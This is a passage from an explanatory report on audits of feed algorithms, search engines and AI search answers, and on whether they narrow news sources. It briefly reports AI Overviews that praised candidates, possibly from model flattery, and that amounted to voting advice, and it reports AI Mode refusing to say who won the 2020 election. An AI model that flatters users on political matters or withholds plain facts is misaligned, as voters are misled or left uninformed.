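|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | +0.25 | +0.16 | +0.56 | +0.30 |
| Very conservative | +0.35 | +0.24 | +0.59 | +0.46 |

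At both points these viewers watched videos further right than the ones YouTube offered, so their own choices narrowed the mix. The recommender still influenced the outcome, because changing its inputs changed what people went on to watch. Yu and colleagues call the new recommendations diverse and cross-cutting, but half the videos the extension played came from centrist outlets, so the average may have moved toward zero without the recommendations becoming more varied. Fewer people were still active in the final week, so that week's averages are less certain.

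The additional news had no detectable effect on political participation, belief in false claims, polarization or support for democratic norms. This null result is weaker evidence than the exposure results because the main test related people's attitudes to how much news they had watched, which was not randomly assigned. The experiment randomly assigned the background videos. YouTube then recommended news, and people chose how much of it to watch.

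### Unchanged opinions do not mean varied results

Recommendations can be narrow without changing people's opinions. Suppose Ana already supports gun rights, and for a month YouTube shows her only videos in favour of them. Her opinion may not change, so a survey would find no effect on her attitudes even though her recommendations were as narrow as they could be. In a 2023 Facebook experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources did not change their political attitudes. This does not mean the original feeds were varied, and the paper's title describes like-minded sources as "prevalent but not polarizing".

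Opinions can also shift without the feed narrowing. In Gauthier's experiment, the Democrats' political content became a little more mixed with the algorithm on, because the share of conservative posts started so low. Among Republicans and independents, whose political content was already split almost evenly, the mix hardly changed, but opinions still moved. A shift in opinion is therefore not proof of a filter bubble, and experimenters have to measure the feed itself to find out whether it has narrowed.

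Whether an experiment finds an effect on attitudes also depends on which change it tests. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used an extension on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, it moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the feeds of 1,256 people. This changed affective polarization by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Gauthier's experiment had no effect on it in seven weeks, so the difference in results is not explained by length alone. Gauthier replaced one whole feed with another, which is a less targeted change than reordering hostile posts.

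Longer experiments are possible but lose many participants. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on X, Facebook and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 entered the analysis, and the last survey got 3,739 responses. Averaged over the five rankings, the gap in warmth toward the two parties shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. One ranking added posts from 95 credible news sources with a range of political leanings, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. It reduced polarization but did not improve knowledge of the news, and people reported worse experiences on the platforms.

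All these experiments change the feeds of only a few thousand people. If a platform changed its ranking for all users, journalists, politicians and other creators would probably adjust what they post. Stray and colleagues expect this to strengthen the effects they measured, but they could not test this with their design. Their extension, like Wang's, worked only on desktop computers, while most social media use is on phones.

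The experiments on X's own feed ended in 2023, Gauthier's in September, ten months before Elon Musk endorsed Donald Trump, and Wang's in December. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán warned that X's algorithm changes constantly, so the results could be different today. Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies data science and complexity, also argued that an algorithm built for engagement could favour different political views in countries where different material is popular.

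Researchers can avoid some of these limits on open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build and run feeds. Condom-Tibau and colleagues set out how to design an experiment on such a network, in which a team could randomise the ranking itself without having to guess what a company had changed. But the results would apply to the feeds the team had built, and researchers would still need to run separate experiments on X and YouTube.

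## When everyone gets the same sources: search engines and AI-written answers

If a search engine sent a whole country to the same two newspapers, tests for differences between users would find none, because everyone's results would match. The fixed-query audits found little personalization on Google beyond location, but that does not rule out this kind of narrowing. In Robertson and colleagues' searches from early 2017, personalization was low, yet a fifth of the domains took nearly all the places in the results.

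Measures of variety within one page can also miss this concentration. Suppose an engine answers 100 queries with ten links each, always to the same ten sites. Each page has 3.32 bits of entropy, the most that ten links allow. The 1,000 links together also have 3.32 bits, but would have 9.97 if each went to a different site. An auditor has to pool the results of many queries to detect this. Because some subjects may have only ten sites worth linking to, the auditor also needs a comparison, such as rival engines' results for the same queries.

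### Video search on five engines

*Auditing Source Diversity Bias in Video Search Results Using Virtual Agents* (Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa, 2021) compared Google with Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo and the Russian engine Yandex on 26 February 2020. The researchers ran two browsers on each of 84 machines in Frankfurt and searched for 31 subjects, such as "joe biden", "vaccination dangers" and "holocaust", in English and in Russian translation. They cleared the browsers before each query so that personal history could not affect the results. The table gives YouTube's share of the first ten videos.

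| Search engine | English queries | Russian queries |
|---|---|---|
| Bing | 87% | 89% |
| Yahoo | 75% | 88% |
| DuckDuckGo | 64% | 92% |
| Google | 34% | 44% |
| Yandex | 21% | 60% |

YouTube's share of video results for the same English queries was 87% on Bing and 34% on Google. YouTube hosts much of the world's video, but that alone cannot explain the difference between the two engines. Google's first ten videos came from about six sites on average, while those on most of the other engines came from two or three.

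The order is surprising because Google owns YouTube. Urman and colleagues attribute it to Google's stated principle of giving any one site no more than two of the top results. But Google's results averaged 3.4 YouTube videos in ten, so it cannot have applied that principle strictly here. The team also found a possible bias against YouTube's competitors. Vimeo, Dailymotion and Rutube each appeared at least once on all the other engines but never on Google. Google may rank them lower, or it may have filled their places with news organisations. One day's results for 31 subjects, most of them political or historical, are not enough to tell which.

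The audit also covered only the dedicated video search. The team cites 2020 checks by *The Wall Street Journal* and the marketing company Moz, which found a YouTube video among the first three in the video row on Google's ordinary results page 94% of the time. Google's results can therefore be more varied in one place than in another.

### News outlets and a shared political lean

Search was the most audited kind of system in Bandy's review, accounting for 25 of the 62 studies. Some of these examined whether Google favours certain news outlets. In the video audit, Google returned established news organisations more often than its rivals did, which Urman and colleagues describe as consistent with earlier audits of Google's text results. No single outlet dominated, and for English queries *The New York Times* had 4% of the places, while Al Jazeera, *The Guardian* and CNN had 3% each. Small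 local papers lose readers when a search engine favours established outlets, even if it spreads results fairly evenly among them.

An engine can also show everyone results with the same political lean. Gonçalves-Sá (2026) describes an audit of four search engines and two language models before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. Bots sent about 4,360 queries through proxy servers that made them appear to be in five EU countries and 15 US counties. In Europe, the search engines mentioned far-right parties and politicians more than expected from polls, past elections or media coverage. In the United States, Google strongly favoured topics that mattered more to Republican voters.

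Three separate benchmarks make it harder to attribute the European result to public interest. But mentions can come from hostile or friendly articles, so the count measures attention rather than support.

### AI Overviews in 243 countries

An AI Overview adds a second set of sources to Google's results page. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) measured how often AI Overviews appear around the world and compared their sources with the ordinary results. They sent Google the same 11,372 English queries from seven countries in autumn 2024 and from 243 countries in late summer and autumn 2025. The paper's headline figure of 24,000 queries comes from rounding this number up and counting it twice.

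Google showed overviews in seven countries in 2024 and in 229 in 2025. In the United States, the share of queries that got one rose from 42% to 67%. The queries were the same in both years, so the increase came from changes at Google, not in what users searched for. The 67% figure applies only to this list of queries, two-thirds of which were questions. Worldwide in 2025, questions got an overview 60% of the time, compared with 12% for searches for a particular website.

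Aral and colleagues measured concentration by ranking sites by traffic, using the network company Cisco's list of the million most popular domains. They report that overviews linked to the top thousand sites significantly more than ordinary results did, and to less popular sites significantly less. Their coverage figures fit poorly with the finding about less popular sites. Of the domains in overviews, 23.3% were missing from Cisco's list, compared with 21.2% in ordinary results, and the team counted missing domains as the least popular group. The main comparison uses only pages that had both kinds of result, which may explain the discrepancy. For now, the evidence is stronger for the shift toward the biggest sites than for the loss of the smallest.

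The team also found that, in every category of query, the sentences of an overview were more alike than the text snippets under ordinary links, as measured by the average dissimilarity of their embeddings. This measure is a weak guide to the range of viewpoints, because sentences written as a single answer tend to resemble each other even when they report several opinions. Snippets from ten sites can agree and still differ in style, and they often break off mid-sentence.

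Overviews used more low-credibility sources than ordinary results did, and more right-leaning and centrist ones. However, the ratings database covered only 18.7% of the domains in overviews and 20.8% of those in ordinary results, and the "low credibility" group also includes sources with a medium rating. None of the seven topic categories was politics, so the study offers little evidence about elections.

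### Baidu and Google

Li and colleagues measured how concentrated the sources in AI-written answers were. They took 500 questions that people had typed into Bing, machine-translated them into Chinese, and ran the English and Chinese versions on Google and on Baidu, China's largest search engine, between 20 June and 10 July 2026. Google produced an AI overview for about 97% of queries in each language. Baidu produced one for 82% of the Chinese queries but only 4% of the English ones, which was too few to analyse.

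| | Baidu, Chinese | Google, Chinese | Google, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with an overview | 410 | 487 | 484 |
| References per overview | 15.0 | 18.6 | 16.7 |
| Different sites across all overviews | 443 | 2,843 | 2,677 |
| Share of the most frequent site | 27.1% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.895 | 0.500 | 0.462 |

Baidu's overviews displayed 15 references on average, but across 410 answers those references led to only 443 sites. Google's Chinese overviews led to more than six times as many. Baidu also owned the sources that appeared most often in its overviews, including its encyclopedia, question-and-answer service and publishing platform. The researchers counted these services separately, so treating them as one company would make Baidu's sources look even more concentrated.

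The reported shares do not fit the paper's stated method of counting each site at most once per overview. Under that method, a site that appeared in all 410 Baidu overviews would have 6.7% of the 6,154 references, so the reported share of 27.1% would be impossible. The counts must include repeated references to a site within one answer, so the share partly measures how often Baidu listed the same site more than once. Repeats do not affect the number of different sites, which supports the same conclusion.

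The Jaccard index between the two engines' lists is low partly because the lists differ in length, which capped the index at 0.16 for Chinese queries. About 23% of Baidu's sites also appeared in Google's Chinese overviews. The team searched from Milan while logged in to a Google account, so a user in Shanghai might get different results from Baidu.

### Election searches in Germany and Australia

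In July 2026 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch sent Google almost 4,500 queries about that September's state elections in Saxony-Anhalt, Berlin and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, using a data interface that Google offers researchers under the EU's Digital Services Act. Reuter (2026) reports in *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* that almost half of the links in the AI Overviews led to fewer than ten sources, and that YouTube appeared disproportionately often. The rest of the top ten were public broadcasters, Wikipedia, other social media, and government and party websites.

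Ten sources supplied half the links, which is a high concentration, but three state elections are also a narrow subject. Election authorities and the competing parties are the obvious places to send a voter. Comparing these links with the ordinary links for the same queries would separate the effect of the summary from that of the subject.

AlgorithmWatch found that the overviews often described candidates' positions in positive terms, possibly because language models tend to flatter the person asking. Spielkamp and Helming (2026), who both work for AlgorithmWatch, write in *KI und Demokratie* that some of the overviews amounted to a kind of voting recommendation. Helming led the audit. Google told AlgorithmWatch that its AI search features draw on a wide range of sources and are built to be neutral and objective.

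Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology, analysed more than 17,000 Google results pages for searches about political issues, politicians, elections and political news, collected in Australia between April and June 2025. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) reports that nearly half of the searches produced an AI overview, although Google had suggested that it would limit the feature for hard news. Searches about political issues got long, structured explanations, often without prominent links beside the claims, while searches about political news got shorter overviews.

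Weinbrand's study mainly classified the parts of an overview, so this account gives no figure for the concentration of sources. The study did find that a site listed in an overview's side panel gets less attention than one linked beside the sentence it supports. Most counts of sources treat the two as equal.

### Answers that come and go

Google decides query by query whether to write an overview. In Germany, AlgorithmWatch got no overviews for questions about opinion polls, but got them for 40% to 50% of questions about parties and candidates. Questions about Saxony-Anhalt produced fewer overviews than questions about the other two states. In Australia, some searches, most often those about political figures and sensitive topics, returned only a notice that no overview was available. The ADM+S Centre points out that users can't tell from this notice whether reliable information was scarce,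 the system had failed or Google had chosen not to answer.

These gaps can change quickly. In the study by Aral and colleagues, 1% of Covid queries got an overview in 2024 and 66% did in 2025. The researchers link the jump to an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2025. But their snapshots are about ten months apart, so they cannot tell when in that period the change happened. The list also contained only 74 Covid queries.

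An audit that measures sources only where an AI overview appears describes a sample that Google selected. If Google withholds overviews on the most disputed subjects, the sources in the audit will differ on average from those a voter sees. Auditors can address this by reporting how often overviews appear for each type of query alongside source concentration.

AI answers can also vary by location. In late October 2026, AI Mode declined to tell users in the United States who had won the 2020 presidential election. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) collects tests by journalists who got a direct answer through connections in Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada. One reporter in Britain got the answer "Biden" until she routed her connection through the United States. Google called the refusal a technical gap. Because everyone in the United States apparently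 got the same refusal, a comparison of two American accounts would have found no difference.

### A noise floor for sentences

Google writes a new overview for each search, while AI Mode carries context from one question to the next, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*. An auditor therefore needs to run each query several times and start a new AI Mode session for every question. In the Tannenbaum audit of AI search tools, the links that ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity gave for the same prompts turned over by 67% from 5 to 6 June 2026, so two lists of equal length would share about half their links.

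That figure comes from one pair of days and 15 prompts about marketing software, and the first day's data did not include Google. The snapshots for 4 and 5 June were identical, perhaps because the data came from a cache. Grossman and colleagues' study of 11,500 queries, which Tannenbaum summarises, is better evidence that Google's answers vary. It found generative search less consistent than ordinary search when researchers repeated a query.

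Random variation makes personalization harder to detect and concentration harder to measure. Suppose that for each overview, the system picks ten links at random from the same pool of 30 sites. Each person sees only ten sites, but the public as a whole sees all 30. An auditor who ran the query once would count ten sources and overstate the concentration threefold.

On 6 June, Tannenbaum found that when two engines were given the same prompt, they had no link in common 85% of the time. For the ten prompts that all four engines answered, no two engines shared any of their first five links. People who use different tools may therefore read quite different sources, even if each tool relies on a few sources. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, traced what five AI models searched for and cited on that year's US Senate races, and describe Grok as relying on *The New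 York Times* and Claude on Wikipedia. The variety between tools helps only people who use more than one, and Google has about 90% of the search market.

### Sources that an answer cites and sources it uses

On an ordinary results page, the links are the result. In a written answer, the system may retrieve a page, use it and leave it out of the citations, or cite a page that contributed almost nothing. Tannenbaum splits the chance that an engine cites a page into two factors:

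P(cited) = P(retrieved) × P(cited, if retrieved)

If an engine retrieves a local newspaper's article for 40% of the relevant queries and cites it in a quarter of those cases, the article appears in 10% of answers. An article that the engine retrieves for only 10% of the queries but always cites appears equally often. An outsider who counts citations can't tell that the engine often retrieves the first article but leaves it out of the answer, while it rarely retrieves the second.

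Strauss and colleagues, whose work the same paper summarises, compared the pages that AI models apparently visited with those they cited in about 14,000 conversations. They found a substantial gap that varied by model. Counting citations may therefore understate the range of pages a model read. It can also overstate the range of sources an answer draws on, if the answer lists many links but closely follows one of them. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare each sentence of the answer with the text of the cited pages.

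### An inbox as a source of personalization

Google personalizes search results only weakly, so most people have seen much the same page, but that could change as users connect Gmail, Google Photos and Calendar to AI Mode. Silva (2026), in *Google's 'New Era for AI Search' May Threaten Democracy*, reports that this option has reached nearly 200 countries and that Google claims more than a billion monthly users for AI Mode. Silva fears that people will lose the shared results that let them argue about the same things. The article offers no measurements, and how far the fear applies depends partly on how many people have connected their accounts.

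Sock puppets are a poor way to check this, because a plausible inbox would need years of invented receipts, bookings and letters. Volunteers have real inboxes, but few would show them to researchers. Researchers might instead ask volunteers to run the same query several times with their data connected and several times without, and to send back only the answers. The repeated runs would show how much the answers vary by chance.

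Even a large effect would not mean that people get different sources. Ana's answer might mention her trip to Leeds and Ben's might mention his daughter's school, while both draw on the same three websites. An audit of connected accounts would have to score the text and the sources separately.

### Narrower or wider

The argument that AI summaries narrow people's sources rests partly on how often people click on search results. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center analysis from July 2025, in which people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Google tends to show summaries for questions that need only a short answer, so some of that gap would exist without them. Aral and colleagues also cite experiments by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who used a language model asked for and consumed a narrower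 range of views than people who used a conventional search engine. AlgorithmWatch warns that fewer visits will weaken news outlets' finances. If small publishers close, every search engine will have fewer sources to choose from.

There is also evidence against narrowing. The Google overviews that Li and colleagues collected displayed 17 to 19 references each, more than the ten links of a traditional results page, and no site accounted for more than 6.6% of the references. Grossman and colleagues found an average Jaccard index below 0.2 between the sources of Google's ordinary results, its overviews and Gemini, Google's chatbot. An overview therefore mostly adds sites that the links below it leave out, so the page as a whole contains more sources than before. Another audit in Tannenbaum's summary, by Allaham and Diakopoulos, found that four AI tools cited a few sites repeatedly and many others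 rarely.

YouTube's measured share of sources can depend heavily on what an auditor counts. PPC Land reports that YouTube was the most cited source in AI Mode's German answers in October 2025, at 40.08%. TechSpot reports that it was also the top source in German AI Overviews about health, with 4.43% of about 466,000 citations. The two figures cover different subjects and products, and they may also have different denominators. If every answer had ten links and 40% of answers included one YouTube link, YouTube would have 4% of all links, so both figures could describe the same behaviour.

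The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Overviews can widen exposure to sources while engagement narrows, because more links on the page do not help a reader who stops at the summary. Auditors who record only the page will tend to find wider exposure, and those who record clicks will tend to find narrower engagement.

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 offered a partial test, because Google displayed live results and Top Stories where AI Overviews might otherwise have appeared. *Google Search clicks to news publishers rose 8x on Election Day* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that the click-through rate rose from 2.6% to 6.3%. That is a 2.4-fold increase, so the rest of the eightfold rise in clicks, a factor of about 3.3, must come from publishers' links appearing more often. People also wanted election news more than usual that day, which would raise both the click-through rate and the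 number of links shown, with or without AI summaries. The total also doesn't show how many publishers shared the extra visits. If all of them went to the same five newspapers, readers clicked more but did not reach more varied sources.
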